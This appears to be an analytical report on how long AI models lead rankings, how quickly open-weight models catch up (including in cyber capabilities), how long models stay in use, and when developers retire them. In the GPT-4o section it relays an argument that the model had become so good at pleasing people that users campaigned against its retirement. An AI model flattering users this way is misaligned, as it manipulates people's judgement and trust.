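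The public can sometimes try a model before its developer announces it. Nano Banana appeared anonymously on Arena on 12 August 2025, two weeks before Google released it. OpenAI released GPT Image 2 on 21 April 2026, but The Technology Express' *OpenAI Launches GPT Image 2 Model Upgrade* describes weeks of speculation about three codenamed models on Arena early that month. The exclusive period for each of these models could be counted from its first anonymous test, its announcement or its general release.

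Even a single published list can mix these dates. Artificial Analysis dates DALL-E 2 to September 2022, when OpenAI ended the waiting list, and DALL-E 3 to September 2023, when OpenAI had announced the model but not yet released it to ChatGPT customers. It dates LTX-2 to October 2025, but Lightricks didn't publish the weights until January 2026, so anyone measuring how long open-weight models lag has to check when the weights were released.

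### Leads on the image rankings

An image model can keep its overall lead after other models gain a feature that only it had. The next table estimates how long recent models ranked first on Arena's text-to-image board, counting from the date Arena added each model until the next leader arrived.

| Model | Developer | Added to the ranking | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 21 November 2025 | 25 |
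| GPT Image 1.5 | OpenAI | 16 December 2025 | 72 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 26 February 2026 | 54 |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 21 April 2026 | 140 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 8 September 2026 | At least 82 |

Later snapshots support the order, but they don't prove that every model ranked first on its first day. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) shows GPT Image 1.5 first in February with 1,248 points, 11 more than the best version of Nano Banana Pro. CodeSOTA's *Arena · Text-to-Image*, an undated copy of the ranking, puts Nano Banana 2 ahead of GPT Image 1.5 by 22 points. On 9 September, The Rundown AI found the two new GPT Image 2.5 models in the top two places and GPT Image 2 third.

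The median of the five image leads is 72 days, however long Sunburst's lead turns out to be, compared with about seven weeks for language models on Epoch AI's index. Arena's text ranking is a closer match in method, and leads there averaged about 35 days, compared with at least 75 days for the five image leads. Image leads seem to have lasted longer, but five leads over one year are too few to establish a lasting difference, and the text average covers an earlier period.

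People don't reliably remember how long these leads lasted. Toback (2026) wrote in *A New Top Banana*, eight days after GPT Image 2's release, that Nano Banana 2 had been on top for months, but it had led for less than two months.

As with language models, OpenAI has led in images for longer than any one of its models has. Its image models held first place for the 222 days from 21 April to 29 November, about as long as the company's 216-day lead on Epoch's index in 2025. Gaps between companies were wider for images than for text. In the last week of November, ITHome reported GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst at 1,430 points, 52 ahead of the best image model from another company, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7. On the text ranking, the best model from outside Google was 15 points behind the leader.

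A new version doesn't always overtake its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT Image 2.6 on 4 November, promising 50% faster image generation and more precise editing (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). At the end of the month, the 2.6 version of Sunburst ranked second on Arena with 1,414 points, 16 behind the older version. Arena listed the new model at its medium setting, which may have lowered its score. A company can also improve speed or price in ways that somewhat reduce the quality voters see.

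The size of a lead depends on which ranking is used and when. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reported that GPT Image 2 took first place on Arena within 12 hours, with 1,512 points and a record lead of 242 over Nano Banana 2. That lead means voters would choose GPT Image 2 about 80% of the time. On Artificial Analysis, where the settings differ, the lead is only 47 points, which means they would choose it about 57% of the time. Two weeks after the launch, Arena revised GPT Image 2's score to reflect votes from its full user base, and by late November the score was 1,382.

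Arena's Vision ranking compares how well models such as GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 answer questions about pictures that users supply. Stanford HAI presents it as a measure of image generation, but we can't use its changes of leader to work out how long an image generator stayed ahead.

### Leads on the video rankings

Video has fewer leads with clear dates, partly because the top models were so close at the start of 2026. In Arena's (2026) text-to-video ranking, a Google model and an OpenAI model tied at 1,370 points on 27 January. On 6 March, a Google model was first with 1,381, but Arena could not rule out first place for any of the top six, so a table of leaders from those weeks would mostly reflect noise.

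ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then took a clear lead with Seedance 2.0. Arena added the model on 21 April, according to its changelog, and by 12 May ranked it first with 1,457 points. Its lead ended around 10 June, when Agentpedia recorded Google's Gemini Omni Flash at 1,527 and Seedance at 1,466. Counted from 21 April, the lead lasted about 50 days, close to the median for language models, though Google's score was still preliminary. Artificial Analysis dates Seedance 2.0's release to March, which would make the lead ten to fourteen weeks.

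Google was first again in late November, with Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash at 1,540 points, according to ITHome. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) dates the model's arrival on Arena to 4 November. If it went straight to first place, it had led for at least 25 days by the end of the week that ITHome covered. Google may also have led all summer, but the two snapshots are almost six months apart, so another company could have led in between.

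In spring, Seedance 2.0 ranked first on Arena, but *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led three of Artificial Analysis's four video categories. By June the two models were tied at 1,211 points for text-to-video with sound, but HappyHorse led by 84 points without sound, enough to win about 62% of votes between the two.

The voters can differ too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a later version of its ranking for videos made from a picture, rates videos with sound using only votes from private evaluators whom the company has checked. Its ratings for silent videos also include public votes from before 2026. The two categories can therefore have different leaders because of the sound, the voters or both.

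A model that leads these rankings at launch can drop quickly. xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0, which Artificial Analysis dates to January 2026, topped that site's text-to-video and image-to-video rankings at launch, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. By June it was fourth there for text-to-video without sound and eleventh for text-to-video with sound. On Arena, no xAI model ranked above fourth even in January.

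## How soon do rivals and open models catch up?

On broad tests, the best open-weight language model is usually about as good as the best closed model was four to seven months earlier. On tests with secret questions, the lag is closer to eight to ten months. Big American companies can trail by just as much. xAI's Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, got a score on Epoch AI's index that OpenAI had passed seven months earlier.

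### Points and months

The simplest way to say how far behind a model is would be to subtract its score from the leader's score on the same day. The alternative is to measure the gap in time:

lag = D − T

D is the follower's release date, and T is the earliest date on which a leading model had reached the follower's score.

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026. It has 152.02 points in the scores behind Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier trend, which differ slightly from those in its July study. The leader that day was Claude Fable 5 with 162.48, 10.46 points ahead. To find T, we look back for the first leader with at least 152.02. GPT-5 Pro fell short in October 2025 with 150.29, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.06 on 18 November. The lag from that date to GLM-5.2's release is 210 days, or 6.9 months.

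A gap in points changes whenever either side releases something. A month after GLM-5.2, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.33 and cut the gap between Chinese models and the leader to about five points. By September the frontier had moved again. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which put Kimi K3 nearly nine points behind although it was as good as ever. Kimi K3's lag at release was 133 days, counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, and later releases don't change that figure. (Moonshot had promised the weights for the end of July, so its lag as an open-weight model would be about two weeks longer.)

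The time measure is imprecise because the frontier rises in steps, so a tiny difference in score can move T by months. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.24 in April 2026, just below GPT-5's 150.00, which gives it a lag of 260 days. With 1.1 more points, it would have passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. T would then be the release date of Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would be 157 days. Both scores are within Epoch's plausible range for the model, 147.46 to 151.23. A single model's lag can easily be wrong by three months, so averages over many models are more reliable.

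The formula also covers only the levels that followers have already reached. No open-weight model released by the end of July had matched GPT-5.5 Pro, which was then 99 days old, so that lag is at least 99 days.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI has produced most of the published estimates. The first three in this table use its general index, and the last uses four separate benchmarks.

| Followers | Period | Lag | What counts as catching up |
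|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months on average | No statistically significant difference from the old leader |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Beating the old leader in at least 5% of resampled data sets |
| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Scoring within one point of the old leader |
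| Models that run on one gaming graphics card | Up to August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Matching the old leader's benchmark results |

Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which the headline rounds to three months, is the average time open-weight models took to match closed models, across the capability levels both had reached. The 90% interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so an increase to four months is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

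The 2026 estimate averages over days instead of levels. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Between open releases, this lag grows by a day every day, so the average will tend to be longer than one taken only on release days, when open models are closest to the leader.

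Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet Epoch AI finds that they trail by twice as long as open-weight models do in its October 2025 estimate. Part of the reason is that the open-weight group includes American models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024 until the release of o1-mini. The one-point rule is also stricter than a significance test when scores are uncertain. And because the Chinese figure is a daily average, the long wait for a match to GPT-4 raises it considerably. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release.

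People who want to run a model at home wait longer, because it must fit on one graphics card. Epoch AI assumed a top gaming card costing less than $2,500. One of the best models that fit in summer 2025 was a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 29 July. It scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, which OpenAI's o3-mini had passed 180 days earlier. It scored 1,382 in Arena's ratings, which o1 had passed 236 days earlier. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

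### Why eight points became four months

For January to May 2026, Epoch reports an average gap of eight points and an average lag of four months. These figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch's trend for the frontier since September 2024 is 14 points a year, and at that pace eight points take 8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule. Because its scores are estimates, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an old leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, even if it scores lower in most of them.

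Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows how much this can matter. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.60 in the data for this estimate. The first leader to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, 153 days earlier. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.19, in 6% of the data sets, Epoch would treat the two as level and start counting only from 5 February, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead. The lag would then fall from 153 days to 74.

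When Epoch required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the old leader's, the average lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month or so is probably because the frontier was rising faster than its trend. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the top score rose by 11.71 points in 259 days, or 16.5 points a year. At that pace, a gain of eight points takes 5.8 months.

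Under the 5% rule, a model with few test results can also count as having caught up partly because limited testing leaves a wide range of plausible scores. Six months is a better starting point than four for estimating when an open model will probably be as good as today's leader, because four months is roughly when the data stop ruling out that it has caught up.

### Public and private tests

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the rule. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each step. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several steps in September 2024, and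 DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. The result is based on about 110 crossings.

The obvious explanation is that open-model developers train for the public tests, either deliberately or through contamination. Epoch AI also suspects this, and names it as one reason its own estimate may be too short. But at least three other things could lengthen the lag on private tests:

- People who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, so that the questions don't reach the developers. Some hosts run the models with small faults that lower their scores.
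- OpenAI has had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the ARC-AGI tests send some of their private questions through closed developers' own systems. Either could raise closed models' scores.
- The private tests cover different subjects. All three of the tests classed as reasoning were private, and reasoning had the longest lag, so secrecy and subject are hard to separate.

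Training for the test makes the lag on public benchmarks look shorter than it is, while the first two items on this list make the lag on private ones look too long. For tasks like those in the benchmarks, the true lag is probably between the two figures. The lag on real work could be longer still, since the big closed developers have more business customers to learn from, but nobody has measured it well.

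In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones. He notes that open models are far behind on a few unusual tests, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, but do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests that developers have little reason to train for. He therefore thinks it would be naive to say that overfitting alone explains their success.

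Findings also conflict on whether the lag is growing. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds nearly the reverse after applying the lag formula to the 23 open-weight models that set a new record for open models on the Artificial Analysis index. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and recent lags have been 2 to 3.5 months. Both findings could be right. The index consists mostly of tests that developers know well, so open models may be keeping up on familiar tasks while falling behind on unfamiliar ones.

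### The lag in hacking skills

Policymakers focus most on the lag in cyber capabilities, the skills to find and exploit weaknesses in software. This lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with those skills.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch said in June that the index combines about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can build a working attack from a known weakness.

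*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it matched closed models from just under seven months earlier. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older.

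AISI says the gap is narrowing, but it may not keep doing so. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat those jumps. Epoch's later figure of six to seven months could mean they are taking longer to do so, though the two organisations use different tests.

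Even a model that trails the state of the art can be dangerous. Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The next table shows the results for two open-weight models. The closed model used for comparison is in brackets.

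| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| AISI's long simulated attack | Just under 7 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | About 7 months or more (did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 6.9 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.5 months (GPT-5) |

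DeepSeek V4 Pro has the shortest lag yaroslavvb has recorded on one general index, but its lag on another is almost four times as long.

### What sets the lag

Lack of computing power is the followers' biggest handicap. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, although Epoch's analysis of trade data is consistent with smugglers having brought more than $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia.

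More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch's rough estimates suggest that xAI used more than seven times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. DeepSeek probably trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1. Followers can use much less because they don't have to discover everything themselves.

Some of what rivals need to catch up is public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1, even though OpenAI had published little about how it worked. Knowing that something is possible can persuade a rival to assign its best people to it.

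Researchers also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Epoch AI doubts that this helps followers much overall, because people move in both directions and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their models.

Copying takes time even when the method is known. If a follower has to train a new model from scratch and the training run takes three months, it can't catch up in much less than three months unless it started before the leader's release. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 2.2-month lag on the Artificial Analysis index suggests that DeepSeek had started its main training run before Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out. If so, DeepSeek was probably already working towards the same goals, and could have used Sonnet 4.6 only in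 the later stages of training.

The lag may also depend on whether someone has just found a new way to improve models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A leading developer pulls ahead at the start of each era, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. DeepSeek's progress fits this pattern. In December 2024, its V3 model was almost ten months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. A few weeks later, its R1 model was only about four months behind o1-preview on several benchmarks. If the pattern holds, the lag will be longer than average just after a breakthrough and shorter when everyone is refining the same idea.

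### How much does distillation help?

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can send a closed model many questions, collect the answers and use them as training data. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, according to Epoch.

The method works for some skills. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get about 25%. A small model apparently learns to solve competition problems from a stronger model's answers much more easily than it picks up broad scientific knowledge.

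Distillation doesn't take much data, either. About 4 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, are enough to distil R1. By one estimate, MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, but that doesn't show how much the data improved its models.

The dispute is over how much of the followers' progress distillation explains. Epoch AI considers it the most convincing of the explanations it examined, and guesses that it makes a follower's computing power go several times further. That would shrink a tenfold disadvantage without removing it. The evidence is thin. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case.

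Lambert thinks followers' ability to buy training material matters more than distillation. Developers now train models largely by having them attempt tasks in *environments*, practice settings that check whether the model succeeded. The leading American companies pay huge sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. On this account, followers keep up on coding because the practice material is for sale, but they would struggle more in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data are private.

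The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If distillation matters most, a leader could lengthen the lag by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview. If environments matter most, keeping the model private would do little, and the lag would depend on how soon the makers of those environments sell them to everyone else. Neither side has the evidence to show which matters more, partly because the companies don't publish what they train on. Both could be partly right, since a model can learn from a stronger model's answers first and then practise on its own. Epoch itself says distillation is unlikely to replace that second stage.

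### Older industries

Rivals in other industries have usually taken longer to catch up. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986*, studied 46 new products and measured how long it took competitors to enter each market. The average fell from almost 33 years for products introduced around 1900 to 3.4 years for those introduced between 1967 and 1986.

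These durations aren't the same as a catch-up lag. Mansfield measured when rivals got the information, which comes before they can sell anything. Agarwal and Gort measured when competitors entered the market, whether or not their products were as good. Even so, open-weight developers often match a closed model in less time than manufacturers once needed just to learn how a rival's product worked. One likely reason is that a rival can start testing a new AI model on the day it goes on sale, and doesn't need a factory to make copies of its own model.

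## How long do people keep using a model?

Researchers kept using a typical 2023 language model at more than half its peak rate for about two years. Software teams that buy models through the company Vercel switch models far sooner. Their use of a new model peaks within a month and has a half-life of about six weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now usually withdraw a general-purpose model after selling it for 12 to 20 months.

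### Use in scientific papers

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them, from 2019 to 2025. Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each citing sentence as background or real use, using the surrounding sentences as context. Real use meant that the model did part of the work behind a scientific result, such as classifying documents, and didn't include polishing the text. About one in five papers, 22,504 in all, met this definition.

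On a hand-labelled sample, the classifier caught only 58% of the sentences that described real use, and its false positive rate was 6%. The study compares each model with its own peak, so missing 42% of uses every year would not change the shape of the curve, but a miss rate that changed over the years would distort it.

*Time to peak* is the age at which the most papers use a model. *Lifespan* is the usage lifespan with the cutoff at half the peak. Because yearly counts are noisy, Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's record and took both figures from the curve:

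use = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × age²

The curve peaks at an age of −β₁ / (2β₂). For the 2023 models together, β₁ is 1.38 and β₂ is −0.45, so the peak comes at 1.38 / 0.90 = 1.5 years. If the peak is set at 1, use stays above half of it for 2 × √(0.5 / 0.45) = 2.1 years. The lifespans in this table are rough calculations made the same way from the published curves.

| Release year | Time to peak (years) | Rough lifespan (years) | Latest peak the data could show (years) |
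|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 2020 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Among the 57 models with a measurable peak, time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan 23% shorter with each later release year. Release year predicts lifespan much better than anything about the model itself. Release year and size together account for 92.0% of the variation in lifespan, and adding developer type, architecture, training type and API access raises that only to 92.4%.

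Trišović says openness matters less than release year, but 53 of the 55 models in that comparison had open weights, so the sample can't show much about openness.

One of the robustness checks is also weaker than it looks. Trišović varied the lifespan cutoff from 30% to 70% of the peak, and the yearly decline stayed between 22% and 23%. It could hardly have changed, because with parabolas, moving the cutoff changes every lifespan by the same percentage. Lowering it from 50% to 30%, for example, makes lifespans 18% longer for old and new models alike.

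### Do newer models really fade faster?

The main objection is that the sample may leave out recent models that peak late. Trišović can measure a lifespan only after a model has peaked, and the data stop at the end of 2025. A 2019 model could peak as late as 6.5 years after release and still count, while a 2023 model had to peak within 2.5 years. If the slower 2023 models are missing for this reason, the remaining ones will look short-lived even if 2023 models as a whole last as long as earlier ones.

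Few models dropped out for this reason. Trišović classified 21 models from 2023, and only one was still rising. When Trišović left out the 2023 models, the yearly fall in time to peak shrank from 27% to 23.5%, and leaving out the 2022 models as well reduced it to 18%. Trišović argues, reasonably, that the fall would have shrunk towards zero if it were purely an artefact, but it did shrink by a third. Starting from 4.0 years for 2019 models, a fall of 27% a year gives a time to peak of 1.1 years for 2023 models, and a fall of 18% gives 1.8 years.

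The 2023 figures are the least reliable, as Trišović warns. They are based on three yearly points, and a parabola passes exactly through any three points, so one low year can create a peak. If Semantic Scholar, the study's database, had not yet added some late-2025 papers by February 2026, the last point would be too low. The study also requires three years of observed use, so a 2023 model that researchers first used in 2024 could not qualify, while a 2019 model with an equally slow start could.

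These checks don't rule out another explanation for the shortening, and Trišović leaves the cause open. Adding each group's time to peak to its release year puts every peak between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. Perhaps the many new models released after ChatGPT drew researchers away from all the older ones at about the same time, when the 2019 models were four years old and the 2022 models were two. In that case, a single event shortened the time to peak, and there is no particular reason to expect it to keep shortening at the same rate.

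It is fairly safe to say that newer models lose users sooner, because most 2023 models had started losing users at an age when the average 2019 model was still gaining them. For the rate of change, 18% a year is a more cautious estimate than 27%, and extending either several years ahead would be a guess. There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers often stop citing a model once it is part of their standard tools, which makes old models look shorter-lived than they are.

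In 2025, six years after both models were released, papers still used Meta's RoBERTa Large at 79% of its peak rate and OpenAI's GPT-2 at 78%. At least nine models from before 2022 were still used at more than half their peak rate that year. Nobody has yet observed the end of these models' lifespans, so estimates of when they will end come from the fitted curve.

### Six weeks on Vercel's gateway

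Vercel's AI Gateway, which connects developers' applications to models from many companies, handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. In its November 2026 report, Vercel found that a model's use peaks within a month of release, and that three in four of the teams using it move to another model within a month of that peak. Of the teams that switched, four in five chose a newer model and six in ten chose one from a different company.

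Neither Clubic nor TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* explains what the six-week half-life measures. If Vercel counts from the peak, a model's use stays above half its peak for six to ten weeks, depending on how fast it climbed. If Vercel counts from launch, use stays above that level for less than six weeks.

A model can quickly lose spending to a cheaper one from the same company. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that Claude Fable 5's share of spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% in July 2026 to 4.9% in August. Nine in ten teams that had used it cut back. More of them moved to Anthropic's own Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, than to any other model.

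Vercel's figures on the age of models fit the same pattern, but they partly reflect the growth of its gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reports that 81% of July's tokens went to models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. It also reports that spending had risen 74% since May. If use grew by 74% in those two months and all of the growth went to new models, those models would have 0.74 / 1.74 = 43% of all use even if no existing customer had switched.

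Some models on the gateway stay in use much longer. TechRadar lists Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from October 2025, among the most widely used a year later, with 20% of teams using it. Many teams use several models at once, and they may keep an old one for a routine job while they try each new release on harder work.

Other vendors report slower turnover. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) estimated that a model's effective life is about six months among people who build applications. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the requests it examined for March 2026, 22 months after OpenAI released it. Tunguz's *The AI Colander* (2026) put customer retention between just under 10% and about 40%, with the highest-retention models near the top of that range after five months.

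Vercel's customers are the ones most likely to switch models, because the gateway's main feature is easy switching. Clubic makes this point too, and warns that gateway users don't represent the whole market. Vercel also has a commercial interest in people believing that models go out of date quickly.

### Why science and software differ so much

A 2023 model took 78 weeks to reach peak use in scientific papers, while a 2026 model takes at most about four weeks to peak on the gateway. The 2023 model's lifespan was roughly 109 weeks, at least eleven times the 2026 model's ten or fewer.

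Part of the gap comes from comparing models of different ages. If scientific lifespans had continued to shrink by 23% a year after 2023, a 2026 model would last about 50 weeks. That would explain a factor of two of the gap and leave a factor of five or more unexplained.

Publication delays explain some of the rest. They vary from weeks for some preprints to years for some journal articles, so a short period of use looks longer in the publication record. If every paper came out exactly a year after its experiment, the peak would move a year later but the lifespan would stay the same. Yearly counts make the timing even less precise. Trišović's method could not have detected it if every researcher had dropped a model after six weeks.

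The effort of switching probably matters most, though nobody has measured how much it contributes. A developer on the gateway can often change models by editing a setting. A researcher who changes models halfway through a project may have to repeat earlier work, because results from two models may not be comparable. Researchers also had more models they could keep, since nearly all of those in Trišović's study have open weights, while most spending on Vercel's gateway goes to closed models. In June 2026, the four biggest American developers received 95% of that spending, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026).

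A forecast of how long a model will be used therefore has to account for who uses it. Six weeks is a reasonable estimate for a team that already uses a gateway and tries every new release, but a poor one for a hospital that has spent months testing a model, or for software that nobody has updated since 2024.

### When the developer ends it

Users of a closed model can't keep using it after the developer shuts it down. The next table gives the time from release to shutdown for some well-known models. For Claude models, the release date is the date in the model's name, which can be slightly earlier than the public release.

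| Model | Released | Shutdown | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August version) | Aug 2024 | Jan 2027 | 29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | Jan 2026 | 22 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | Dec 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Dec 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb 2025 | Jun 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2027 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Jun 2026 | 13 |
| GPT Image 2 | Apr 2026 | Feb 2027 | 10 |
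| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | Nov 2025 | Mar 2026 | 4 |

GPT-5 led Epoch AI's index for 61 days, but customers will have had 491 days to use it when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and lists its active models as staying available for at least a year. Users of Claude 3 Opus had 189 days' notice, but every announcement since December 2025 has given between 60 and 62. Anthropic's 2025 models also lasted less time than its 2024 models, with a median of 13 months compared with 16.5.

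OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. The company doesn't always seem to keep this promise. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4.1 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January.

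Google promises "advance notice" without saying how much. Its *Gemini deprecations* page gives only the earliest possible shutdown dates, which can change. In early June 2026 the page listed Imagen 4 for shutdown on 24 June, but on 15 June Google moved the date to 17 August, according to a copy of its release notes from Tech Dev Notes (2026). The page also gave 16 October as the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* shows Google still announcing changes for Gemini 2.5 models on 1 December. Google can give much less notice for preview models. On 11 November 2025, it announced that two preview versions of Veo 3 would shut down the next day.

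These schedules constrain scientists. The number of papers using 2023 models peaked 18 months after the models' release, and Anthropic would now have retired a typical model by that point. Someone starting a two-year study today with a closed model will probably lose access to it before the study ends, unless the developer makes an exception. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again. Amazon's Bedrock service sets its own retirement dates for Claude.

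### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has withdrawn it more than once. Around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI unexpectedly removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. LPCentre's *OpenAI Ends ChatGPT Four API* recounts that the removal caused confusion and OpenAI restored access. By the time Datadog reported on its March 2026 data, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good.

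Developers had a different timetable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* covered the withdrawal of the API version that was kept matched to ChatGPT's, for which OpenAI gave three months' notice. The dated versions remained on sale and will close in January 2027. The end date for GPT-4o could therefore be given as August 2025, early 2026 or January 2027, depending on the product.

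Many users campaigned to keep GPT-4o. VentureBeat relays the argument that their campaign was a warning sign, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Either way, the campaign shows that some people would have kept using GPT-4o in ChatGPT if OpenAI had let them. A forecaster studying what users want should therefore treat its lifespan there as censored.

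## How fast does a new method or kind of product become standard?

In five well-known cases, it took a median of six months after a new pattern was first shown publicly for most leading developers to offer it. The first rival copied it after a median of four months, or two months counting from the product that made the pattern popular. Businesses that buy AI adopt new patterns more slowly than the companies that make it.

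### Four milestones and eight developers

Spread time is the time from a pattern's first public showing until most leading developers offer it. It is also useful to know when a rival first copied the pattern, which suggests how hard it was to reproduce, and when a new model without it would seem incomplete.

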